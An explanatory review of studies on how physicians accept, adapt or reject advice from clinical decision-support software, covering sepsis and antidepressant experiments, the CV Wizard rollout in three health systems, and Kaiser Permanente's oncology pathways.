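The share of recommendations that physicians accept does not measure how often they accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Suppose a system disagrees with two physicians about the same 100 patients, and the system is right about 60 of them and the physicians about the other 40. Dr A accepts the advice for exactly the 60 patients where it is right, and so chooses correctly for all 100. Dr B also accepts the advice for 60 patients, but it is right for only 36 of them. Dr B chooses correctly for only 52 patients, which are those 36 and the 16 for whom Dr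 B rejected wrong advice.

If a hospital urges its physicians to trust the software more, they may reject less of its good advice but also accept more of its bad advice.

To detect algorithm aversion, researchers have to compare how physicians respond to the same advice from software and from a human adviser. A physician who rejects good advice from software may not be averse to algorithms. If they would have rejected the same advice from a colleague, they are confident in their original plan.

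### Advice from software and from colleagues

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 written sepsis cases each. For some cases, the doctors had no advice. For others, they saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the doses that the AI Clinician recommended, or those recommended doses with a chart of the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation.

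Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's doses prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. The difference was 70 ml an hour for doctors who saw their colleagues' doses. For both fluids and vasopressors, only the AI Clinician's influence was statistically significant. These results show no sign of algorithm aversion, but they don't prove that doctors prefer software to colleagues. The two sources suggested different doses, and a doctor has less reason to change a prescription that is already close to the advice.

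The chart did not affect how far doctors changed their prescriptions toward the advice. On average, they rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it more highly did not follow the advice more closely. Some commented that the patient data it listed made no physiological sense. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice either, so surveys of physicians' opinions may predict poorly whether a system will change their prescriptions.

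The experiment measured influence, but nobody judged whether the new doses were better than the old ones. As evidence of over-reliance, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of diagnosis in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

### A list of antidepressants with the wrong drug at the top

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, most of them psychiatrists, responded to good and bad advice. Each clinician chose a drug for a fictitious patient 17 times, five times without advice and 12 times with it. The advice was a list of five drugs with one highlighted as the top recommendation. Each drug had one score for the patient's chance of staying on it for at least three months and another for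 the risk of stopping it.

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had already rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0). In eight of the 12 lists, the highlighted drug was one of the best. In the other four, the researchers had replaced it with one of the worst, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

| Situation | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
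|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Good drug highlighted | 0.384 |
| Bad drug highlighted | 0.299 |
| All lists, good and bad | 0.356 |
| Always choosing the highlighted drug | 0.667 |

Bad advice lowered clinicians' scores by a statistically significant amount, and good advice raised them by too little to be significant. Good advice was twice as common, so the two effects cancelled out. Clinicians would have scored almost twice as much if they had always chosen the highlighted drug, so they passed over a great deal of good advice.

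Clinicians had some reason to pass over the good advice. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether clinicians distrusted algorithms in particular.

Jacobs and colleagues also tested several kinds of explanation. None of them significantly improved the use of good advice or protected clinicians from bad advice. The lowest score, 0.262, came when a bad recommendation appeared with a short list of the patient features behind it. That was significantly worse than having no advice, but bad advice without any explanation scored 0.298, so the list may not have caused the drop. Physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey forty years earlier had wanted explanations more than anything else, but explanations did little to improve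 decisions in either of these experiments.

Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the highlighted drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar. The more familiar clinicians were more confident but tended to score lower. They also rated the recommendations as more helpful, although they followed them less.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

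Choosing an antidepressant is a single decision, but treating sepsis involves several, so a physician can follow part of a recommendation and reject the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat four patients from past records. Eighteen were physicians and six were advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to raise, lower or maintain fluids and vasopressors.

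The clinicians treated one patient without advice. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had rebuilt on newer records. One recommendation was plain text, the next came with a chart of influential patient data, and the last with a chart of five treatments ranked by the program's score. The researchers chose patients for whom the program disagreed with usual practice.

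Clinicians chose exactly what the program recommended in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. With only 24 decisions for each type of display, the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians found the advice more useful with the chart of patient data than as plain text, and said it increased their confidence more, but they did not follow it more often. They found cases more difficult with the ranked chart than with no advice. Clinicians always saw the displays in the same order, so familiarity with the program may explain some of these differences.

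The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud revealed four patterns of behaviour:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice. It never affected their decisions, though it sometimes made them less confident.
- Twelve negotiated with it, accepting some parts and changing or postponing others.
- Three considered it as a whole, following it when they were unsure and dismissing it when they were not.
- Two relied on it, accepting at least part of every recommendation.

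One of the negotiators agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see whether they worked. Another welcomed a specific dose of fluid because it meant one less thing to decide. In 14 of the 36 decisions in this group, the clinician agreed with the program about fluids or about vasopressors, but not both. Counting only exact matches would classify all 14 as disagreements.

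Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice whatever its quality, while novices followed it even when it was wrong. In their own study, both clinicians who relied on the advice were senior physicians, which doesn't fit that pattern, but two people are too few to overturn the earlier results.

Several clinicians had specific reasons to doubt the program. Eleven wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. The program could also recommend very small doses, such as 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one physician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Another reported "rapidly losing faith" in the program after it advised starting a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. This resembles algorithm aversion, which often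 follows an apparent error, though trusting the program less was sensible if its advice really was wrong.

Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues observed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 fellows (physicians in advanced specialist training) to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. The displays combined eight kinds of information, which they called reasoning cues, including unusual features of the patient, a risk score, how often past clinicians had chosen a treatment, and a recommended plan.

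One patient, a man in his seventies, may have had too much fluid in his body. Every display for his case mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six who saw no display considered them. Listing a treatment can therefore affect whether physicians consider it, even if they don't accept the ranking.

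For another patient, one display showed a history of heart valve disease, which could make extra fluid dangerous. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked more closely and concluded that the valve problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid, although the program would have suggested the opposite. Some physicians abandoned a plan when they saw that hardly any past clinicians had used it for similar patients. Only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient, so the study is better evidence of how such influences work than of how common they are.

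### One recommendation or several options

A list of options might reduce over-reliance because it leaves a physician more room for judgement than a single recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this idea in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a much larger experiment that used the software from the study of reasoning cues.

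The software finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors the patient then received. It ranks the combinations by the share of patients in each group who later died in hospital, and recommends the one with the lowest share.

The researchers first tested the software on the records of 6,928 other patients, using importance sampling, the method that had produced such high estimates for the AI Clinician's doses. The estimated value of the software's recommendations was 2.97 points higher than that of the physicians' actual treatments, on a scale from roughly −15 for death to +15 for survival. But the advantage disappeared in two types of complex case: patients with abnormal results in at least five organ systems, and patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. The estimates for both types were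 slightly lower than those for the physicians' treatments, though not significantly. Severe illness alone did not significantly reduce the advantage.

In the study of reasoning cues, the software rated giving neither fluids nor vasopressors as the best choice for two patients with low blood pressure. Confounding may have contributed to this poor advice, since many of the past patients who received neither treatment may already have been recovering.

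In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians each worked through four to six complex sepsis cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments. Five specialists who had not seen the software's advice had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers counted the treatments with the highest rating in each case as optimal. Each physician received advice in one randomly assigned format, except on one randomly chosen case, for which they received no advice.

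| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Estimated optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did better with one recommended treatment than with options to avoid (p = 0.002), which was the only statistically significant difference between formats. In the planned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Physicians also did better with the single recommendation than with no advice (p = 0.077) or options to consider (p = 0.14), but chance could explain both differences. The experiment therefore doesn't show that physicians did better with advice in any format than without it.

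Physicians did much better with the single recommendation (56.3%) than they would have done by obeying it (31.8%). The second figure is an estimate, which the researchers simulated from the choices of physicians without advice. But the gap is so large that physicians must have rejected many poor recommendations and chosen something better.

Physicians often adapted the advice by choosing an adjacent treatment. The treatments form a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and an adjacent treatment is one step away from the recommendation in either fluids or vasopressors, but not both. For example, if the software recommends no fluid and one vasopressor, then up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor is adjacent.

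| Quality of the single recommendation | Adjacent treatment chosen without advice | Adjacent treatment chosen with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |

Physicians shifted to choosing adjacent treatments more often when the advice was poor and less often when it was good. The difference between these changes was significant, but the increase after poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Physicians tended to accept the advice about fluids and change the advice about vasopressors.

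In the case of a woman with sepsis from a kidney infection, some physicians chose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. The advice raised the share who chose this plan by 24 percentage points. The software could not have recommended it, because none of its 12 treatments depended on how the patient responded.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move partway towards it. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that it made them second-guess their plan, which supports this explanation. One participant described feeling "like someone else was watching over me". But only seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it.

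A simpler possible explanation is that the best treatment happened to lie between the physicians' usual choice and the recommendation, so anyone who compromised would have chosen it without recognising that the advice was poor. Six cases are too few to rule out this coincidence, and the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data.

The experiment also found signs of over-reliance in every format. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. When the software listed poor options to consider, 17.8% of physicians chose one of them, compared with 1.8% without advice. When the software wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

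Participants' comments suggest why the longer lists did not help. Some were frustrated to see opposing options with similar predicted results. In the group that saw options to avoid, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

### Why more options increased acceptance in primary care

In primary care, by contrast, offering more alternatives made physicians more willing to change their plans. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American physicians two written cases, each with an existing plan. One patient had hip arthritis and was about to see a surgeon. The alternative was to try a new anti-inflammatory drug in addition to the referral. The other patient had back pain and wanted more oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began to order it, an alert suggested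 an anti-inflammatory drug instead.

Half the physicians saw one suitable drug in each case. The others saw two for the hip patient and two, three or four for the back patient.

| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip arthritis | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

The overall difference was statistically significant. It contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which fewer physicians chose to try a drug for a similar hip patient when they had two drugs to choose from (28%) than when they had only one (47%). Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that a harder choice makes physicians stay with their existing plan.

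Altinger and colleagues considered whether the new result could come from random choice. A physician who picks at random will choose an alternative half the time when there is one, two-thirds of the time when there are two, and 80% of the time when there are four. In the back pain case, the shares were 55.2% with two alternatives, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. They did not rise steadily, which counts against random choice, though each of these groups had fewer than 70 physicians.

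This result conflicts less with the sepsis experiment than it seems to, because Altinger and colleagues measured whether physicians switched to a listed drug, whereas Sivaraman and colleagues mainly measured whether physicians chose well. In the sepsis experiment, options to consider did increase how often physicians chose a listed treatment, from 15.6% to 38.5%.

Whether switching to a listed treatment helps patients depends on which treatments are listed. In the primary care cases, all the alternatives were suitable, so a physician who switched was unlikely to make a poor choice. In the sepsis cases, physicians who always chose from the options to consider would have made an optimal choice 31.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. At those rates, if 20 typical physicians each gave up their own plan for a listed option, they would make about three fewer optimal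 choices in total.

The lists also differed in whether their options were compatible. The anti-inflammatory drugs were all alternatives to an opioid, so a physician could decide to try a non-opioid before choosing among them. The sepsis list could include opposite treatments, and the physician had to choose between them without knowing which to trust. Physicians may therefore be persuaded to change a habit when they see several similar, well-supported drugs, whereas conflicting treatments may only add to the difficulty of a hard decision.

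Altinger and colleagues conclude that offering several alternatives may improve care. Their experiment supports this only where the alternatives are better than the existing plan. Because they designed the cases so that keeping the plan was also reasonable, the 62.1% rate does not in itself indicate better care than the 44.0% rate.

### Position on the list

The drugs in Altinger's experiment were listed in no order of preference. None of these treatment experiments presented physicians with the same treatments in different orders, so they can't show how much difference it makes for a drug to be listed first instead of third.

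The closest evidence comes from diagnosis. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) studied Quick Medical Reference, a program that lists possible diagnoses in order. Seventy internal medicine residents each wrote down their diagnoses for four difficult cases, used the program, and then revised their diagnoses. The researchers analysed the last screen each resident viewed for each case, which they had for 272 of the 280 cases.

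Residents held strongly to their initial diagnoses. When they changed them, the changes were related to whether the correct diagnosis appeared among the program's top ten. But the researchers did not assign the diagnoses' positions on the list. Residents decided how to use the program, and those who already suspected the correct diagnosis were more likely to get the program to rank it high. A resident's skill could therefore explain both the high ranking and a correct final diagnosis.

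The way treatments are grouped also affects physicians' choices, separately from the order in which they are listed. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which some primary care physicians saw the more aggressive treatments grouped on a single line and the preferred ones listed separately. This made them 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment. Screen designers can therefore influence prescribing without changing the available treatments.

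### What written cases leave out

A vignette gives physicians and the software much the same information, so physicians have fewer chances to soundly override the software than they would when treating real patients.

A written case also has no patient outcome, so researchers compare the physician's choice with experts' opinions, as MYCIN's evaluators did. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, the specialists' ratings of 28 of the 88 treatments differed so much that the specialists had to discuss them before settling on a score. Many of the intensive-care clinicians said they would give a little fluid and see how the patient responded, which a written case doesn't allow.

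Participants who don't see results can't learn how often the software is right. Trust in a real system may grow or collapse over months of use, and a visible mistake may do lasting damage. None of these experiments followed physicians long enough to observe these changes, so they are weak tests of algorithm aversion that develops after an error.

The cases and participants were also unusual. Sivaraman and colleagues chose patients for whom the advice was controversial or the decision was complex, so their acceptance rates don't apply to routine prescribing. Most of the physicians in the 2026 experiment worked at academic hospitals, and all had volunteered for a study involving AI. The researchers also showed every participant the advice, whereas physicians in a busy clinic may never open it.

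More realistic simulations remove some of these limits. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes one in which physicians examined a mannequin and reviewed its data while an experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked for prescriptions. In a physical simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians who can examine a simulated patient can still be influenced, but researchers can't tell from a mannequin whether the change would have helped.

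### Risk figures and recommendations for real patients

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares two studies that tested two formats of software on real patients at a hospital in Utrecht. The software predicted each surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic, a risk that preventive drugs can reduce.

In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned 79 physicians in the anaesthesia department either to see the predicted risk on screen during each operation or to work as usual. The physicians treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. Those who saw the risk gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients did not have less nausea and vomiting.

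The researchers then added a recommendation, based largely on international guidelines, to the risk figure and compared patients treated before and after the change. This time, physicians' prescribing improved and fewer patients felt sick. Kappen and colleagues suggest that a percentage alone leaves physicians with the extra work of deciding whether a risk of, say, 40% calls for one drug or two. Many physicians make such decisions by intuition and may regard nausea as a minor concern during an operation.

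The comparison favours giving a recommendation, but it is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial of both formats. The second study had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the improvement. Of its 42 senior physicians, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more preventive drugs. Kappen and colleagues reply that prescribing and nausea both changed in line with patients' predicted risk, as expected if the recommendation caused the improvement.

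The recommendation also had stronger evidence behind it than the advice in the sepsis experiments. Randomised trials had already shown that the preventive drugs work, so physicians who followed the recommendation were giving more patients a treatment of known benefit. The risk model itself was only moderately accurate. Given one patient who would feel sick and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the correct patient 68% of the time.

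## How clinic time, workflow and management affect use

At the Utrecht hospital, the software put its figures on the physician's screen during each operation, but in primary care, somebody usually has to open or print a ranked list before a physician can accept or override it. Three American health systems introduced CV Wizard, which ranks ways to lower a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke, but their use of it varied widely.

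### One system in three settings

The first setting was HealthPartners, the Minnesota group that developed CV Wizard, which employs its own physicians and runs its own clinics. The second was 42 community health centre clinics run by eight separate organisations. These clinics treat mostly low-income patients, whether or not they can pay, and had the program from September 2018. The third was Essentia Health, a largely rural system in Minnesota, North Dakota and Wisconsin, which used a version for people with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). Saman, Allen and colleagues surveyed Essentia's clinicians for *Clinician perceptions of a clinical decision support system to reduce cardiovascular risk* (2022).

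| | HealthPartners | Community health centres | Essentia Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 71–77% of targeted visits | 19.8% of eligible visits | 42% of clinicians used it for at least half of their patients with high reversible risk |
| Clinicians who would recommend it | 94% | – | 72% |
| Clinicians who said it saved time in discussing heart risk | 93% | – | 40% |

At Essentia, 53% of clinicians said the list made visits longer, and only 38% were "very" or "extremely" satisfied with it. Some of the others may have been fairly content, which helps to explain why 72% still recommended it. Fewer than half of the clinicians invited answered the survey, and only about 60 people who had the list answered these questions.

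Essentia's clinicians valued the risk score more than the suggestions. About 78% found the ten-year risk useful, but 42% to 51% said the same of the suggestions on any one risk factor, such as blood pressure or smoking. Only 16% to 33% thought the suggestions helped get patients to act.

### Who opens the list

CV Wizard relies on rooming staff, the nurses and medical assistants who take patients to the exam room and measure their blood pressure. When they enter the reading, the software checks the patient's record and shows an alert if the patient qualifies. One click displays the list and another prints it. Staff give the patient a simple version and leave a more detailed one on the door for the clinician to read before going in.

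Sperl-Hillen and colleagues gave this job to rooming staff because clinicians often ignore on-screen prompts, while nurses and assistants usually act on them. The list also saves clinicians a search. In an earlier study, primary care clinicians needed four minutes and 52 mouse clicks to find 80% of the information for judging a patient's heart risk and treatment options.

CV Wizard's use rate largely measures what rooming staff do, because the physician may never see the list if they skip the alert. Low use therefore does not mean that physicians rejected the advice. Hauschildt, Lyon-Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Adoption of shared decision-making and clinical decision support for reducing cardiovascular disease*, surveyed 44 clinicians who had access to the program, mostly in the community clinics. Twelve did not use it, and they could give more than one reason: six said that the list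 was usually not ready when they went in to see the patient, six that visits were too short, six that they forgot about it, and four that they did not find it useful. The survey also asked all 44 what would make them use it more, and the most common answer was having the printout before each visit.

This survey is only a rough guide because half the answers came from one organisation, nobody knows how many clinicians received the invitation, and the researchers did not survey rooming staff. They had planned to watch clinicians use the list, but in four days of visiting clinics they saw this only a few times.

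Essentia set a goal of printing the list of recommendations for 80% of eligible patients. Staff routinely printed it, but clinicians often did not use it during the visit. Saman and colleagues attribute this to printer faults, printers too far from the patient rooms, too many alerts and lack of time. A use rate that counts printed lists can therefore overstate how many recommendations physicians have considered.

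### Visit length and competing demands

Hauschildt and colleagues also analysed 80,195 community clinic visits at which the alert appeared. Staff used the list at 27% of them. The 19.8% in the table is lower because it covers all primary care visits by eligible patients.

Staff used the list at 28.8% of visits scheduled for at least 20 minutes and at about 21% of shorter ones. After adjustment for other differences, use was 26% more likely at the longer visits. Running late made much less difference, with use at 26.0% when the clinician was more than ten minutes behind schedule and about 27% otherwise. Staff still left the list unopened at more than 70% of the longer visits, so lack of time, a common complaint, cannot be the whole explanation.

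The reason for the visit also affects use. Pratt, Saman and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the implementation of a clinical decision support tool in primary care*, interviewed 11 clinicians, six rooming staff and seven managers at Essentia. Clinicians mostly used the list at check-ups and visits for long-term conditions, and seldom when a patient came with an acute problem. This is often reasonable, because a patient with pneumonia needs treatment that day and a list of ways to prevent a heart attack over ten years can wait. Some clinicians also kept the list from patients who seemed overwhelmed or unmotivated. This may have spared some of those patients discouragement, but others may have benefited from discussing the list.

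Clinicians disagree about whether the list saves time, and both sides may be right. It saves the work of looking up risk factors, but it can also add a conversation about smoking that would not otherwise have happened. One clinician told Pratt and colleagues that the list had changed the priorities in a visit. Previously, the clinician spent 80% to 90% of the visit on blood sugar and insulin and mentioned smoking in the last three minutes.

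Adding more topics to a program can lower its use rate, the share of flagged visits at which it is used. When HealthPartners' software targeted only patients with high reversible heart risk, it flagged 20% to 25% of adult visits. With cancer screening included, it flagged about 60%, and Sperl-Hillen and colleagues saw the use rate begin to fall. A lower rate can still mean more lists. For example, out of 100 visits, a 75% use rate with 25 flagged visits gives about 19 lists, while a 50% rate with 60 flagged visits gives 30. But staff who see an alert for most patients may stop treating it as a sign that this patient needs particular attention.

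Community health centres have less freedom to lengthen visits. Public programmes pay them less for care than private insurers would, which encourages them to see more patients for less time each. A manager who wants clinicians to spend ten minutes discussing the ranked list may have to accept less income for the centre.

### Training, feedback and managers

HealthPartners trained clinicians, rooming staff and managers together at in-person lunch sessions, repeated periodically. It then sent managers and medical directors reports of how often each clinic and each named clinician used the list. In Sperl-Hillen and colleagues' experience, these reports and the support of clinic leaders did the most to keep use high. They also tried paying clinicians or rooming staff for high use, but stopped because use was about the same without the payments.

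The community clinics received much of the same help. Their representatives attended compulsory online sessions, and the researchers sent guides, posters and, as a playful reminder, wizard hats. Each clinic also got monthly reports on its use, overall and by clinician. These reports alone were therefore not enough to produce high use.

Use in the community clinics also declined with time. Compared with the first months after training, use was 7% less likely after 5 to 13 months and 24% less likely after 14 to 18 months. Hauschildt and colleagues suspect staff turnover contributed, because new employees may not have learned about the program. Retraining is expensive for these centres, which earn nothing while staff are in training.

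Hardly any of the Essentia staff whom Pratt and colleagues interviewed could remember their training on CV Wizard, and nobody could recall how to open the list manually during a visit. In the survey, only 35% of clinicians said they understood well why the software flagged some patients and not others. Several interviewees felt that administrators were launching too many projects at once, including CV Wizard.

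Local organisation probably explains much of the difference in use between clinics. At patients' first eligible visits, use ranged from 0% in one community clinic to 59% in another, although both had the same software and were offered the same training. The eight organisations had different routines for preparing patients, which made it harder to teach one way of using the list. But no trial has randomly varied the training, the reports or the support from managers, so how much each contributed is unknown. HealthPartners' clinicians also had better-insured patients and a program that their own colleagues had designed.

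### What happened to patients

HealthPartners tested CV Wizard in a randomised trial of 20 primary care clinics. The participants were adults without diabetes or heart disease who smoked or had high blood pressure or uncontrolled cholesterol (O'Connor, Sperl-Hillen and colleagues, *Point-of-care prioritized clinical decision support reduces cardiovascular risk in adults*). Over 14 months, CV Wizard's list lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk of patients with high reversible risk by 2.3 percentage points compared with usual care. If the risk equation is right, 100,000 such patients would have 2,300 fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in ten years. The trial did not count these events, but the result is good evidence that clinics that use the list regularly can improve patients' risk factors.

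*Effect of Clinical Decision Support at Community Health Centers* found no such benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 15 organisations, with 70 clinics and 18,578 eligible patients, either to have the list or to continue without it. In the control clinics, the software calculated the same risks but showed nobody the results. The table gives the average yearly change in percentage points, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

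| Patients compared | Measure | Clinics with the list | Control clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | Ten-year risk | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| All patients | Reversible risk | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Starting risk of 20% or more | Ten-year risk | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Starting risk of 20% or more, list used at least once, with matched controls | Ten-year risk | −0.9 | −0.3 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the first three favoured the control clinics. (In their discussion, the researchers state that high-risk patients as a whole improved more in the clinics with the list, but their own results show the opposite.)

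They attribute the lack of benefit to low use, which does dilute an effect:

average effect = share of patients for whom the list is used × effect on those patients

Suppose using the list lowers a patient's risk by 2 points. Average risk would then fall by 1.5 points in a clinic that uses it for 75% of patients, but by only 0.4 points in one that uses it for 20%. A trial would need about 14 times as many patients to detect the smaller difference, and the researchers had planned theirs around differences of 1.5 to 3 points.

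Staff used the list at 19.8% of visits but at least once for about 61% of patients, so dilution was probably less severe than the visit rate suggests. If one use were enough to produce the full 2-point improvement, the average across all patients would be 1.2 points.

Low use also cannot explain why the control clinics did better, because it can shrink a benefit towards zero but not reverse it. A more likely reason is that the two groups differed from the start. With only 15 organisations, chance can easily leave the groups unequal. In the control clinics, 61% of patients were non-Hispanic white, compared with 35% in the intervention clinics, and average reversible risk was higher (9.7% against 7.9%), which left more room for improvement. The statistical models also did not account for which organisation a clinic belonged to, so the differences are probably less certain than reported. The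 trial is therefore poor evidence that the list did harm, but it also does not support the claim that the list helped these clinics' patients overall.

The last row of the table is the researchers' main evidence that the list worked when staff used it. It compares patients for whom staff used the list with similar patients in control clinics. The patients with the list improved by 0.9 points, while the matched controls improved by only 0.3. But 0.9 is slightly less than the 1.0-point improvement among all high-risk patients in the same clinics as the patients with the list, and high-risk patients in the control clinics improved by 1.4 points overall. The apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on which control patients the researchers matched.

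The suggestion that repeated use brought more benefit has a similar problem. Among patients who began with a reversible risk of at least 10%, those for whom staff used the list more than once improved by 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for those for whom staff never used it. Repeated use looked better only because its matched controls hardly changed. Clinicians may have returned to the list for patients whose risk was proving hard to lower, which would make the list look less effective than it was. Matching on age, income and number of visits cannot show whether this happened.

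### Whether physicians followed the order

In *Does Clinical Decision Support Increase Appropriate Medication Prescribing for Cardiovascular Risk Reduction?*, Boston, Larson and colleagues (2023) used the same trial to study whether clinicians prescribed according to the ranking. They examined 106,769 visits where the software recommended a type of drug the patient was not yet taking, and checked for a new prescription within seven days.

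| Drug recommended | Prescribed when ranked first or second | Prescribed when ranked third to sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| Diabetes | 41.9% | 22.0% |
| Cholesterol and other blood fats | 7.6% | 12.6% |

For blood pressure and diabetes, clinicians' treatment choices seem to have matched the software's ranking both in clinics that could see the list and in control clinics that could not. The software ranks blood pressure high when a patient's reading is far above target, and a physician who sees a reading of 180 will usually treat it without being told to. The agreement is therefore concordance, and much of it would have occurred without the software. Boston and colleagues conclude that ranking a treatment higher seems to increase prescribing, but the figures above don't show this because they combine visits where clinicians saw the list with visits where they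 did not. To support the conclusion, the gap in prescribing between high-ranked and low-ranked drugs would have to be larger when clinicians saw the list.

The result for cholesterol drugs also appeared in every group, so the list did not cause it either. Boston and colleagues suggest that many patients with a high-ranked cholesterol problem had already refused a statin or stopped one because of side effects, while patients with a lower-ranked problem may have been hearing the advice for the first time. If so, clinicians who passed over the top recommendation often knew about an earlier conversation that the ranking did not reflect.

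Comparing visits where staff used the list with visits where they didn't makes the list look better, but this comparison has a similar weakness. The table shows the adjusted prescribing rates. The third column is a rough calculation that assumes staff used the list at 27% of these visits, the rate Hauschildt and colleagues found.

| Drug recommended | List used | List not used | All visits in clinics with the list (estimate) | Control clinics |
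|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.9% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 34.9% |
| Cholesterol and other blood fats | 11.3% | 7.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Stopping smoking | 9.9% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 6.6% |

Clinicians prescribed all three types of drug more often when staff had used the list than when they had not. For blood pressure drugs, however, the rate when staff had used the list was no higher than in the control clinics. For cholesterol drugs, the overall rate was about the same in clinics with and without the list. This pattern would arise if staff tended to open the list at visits where a new prescription was already likely, such as a long appointment about heart disease. Only prescribing of drugs for stopping smoking may have increased overall, by about one percentage point.

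### Kaiser Permanente's cancer pathways

Kaiser Permanente, a health system with about 320 oncologists, achieved high use with a different design. Its treatment pathways are flowcharts inside the electronic record (Ichiuji, Asakura and colleagues, 2024, *Improving routine use of clinical pathway decision support*). The oncologist clicks through the features of the cancer, such as its stage and mutations, and reaches a preferred treatment and sometimes alternatives. Clicking on a treatment starts the order for it.

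Oncologists previously had to search for a treatment protocol by keyword and then order it in several steps. The designers limited the pathways to at most three additional clicks. The pathways help oncologists with an order they have to place anyway, whereas CV Wizard adds a task to a visit that may be about something else.

In the first quarter after the launch in February 2020, oncologists placed about 9% of eligible orders through the pathways. From April 2022 to January 2023, the share stayed above 75%. Ichiuji and colleagues report that over 90% of oncologists used the pathways within two to three years, but this counts anyone who ordered through them even once. The share of orders is the better measure of routine use, though it includes orders for the alternative treatments as well as the preferred ones, and it misses oncologists who read a pathway, disagreed and ordered something else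 in the usual way.

Kaiser neither required its oncologists to use the pathways nor paid them to do so, but they still faced some pressure. The chiefs of oncology adopted a goal of 70% use and received monthly reports on their physicians, and there was friendly competition between regions and medical centres. By contrast, oncologists at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, had to enter a reason whenever they departed from a pathway, according to *Integrating Academic and Community Cancer Care and Research through Multidisciplinary Oncology Pathways*. In the early version of the system, they also had to return to the patient's record to place the order.

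Ichiuji and colleagues think trust mattered most. Kaiser's own specialists wrote the pathways, colleagues in every region reviewed them, and the teams update them every quarter. Users sent 76 comments in nearly three years, including requests for 12 new pathways, ten of which the teams added. But Kaiser introduced the convenient ordering, the trusted authors and the monthly reports together, without a comparison group, so the study cannot show which of them raised use. It also did not measure whether patients did better.

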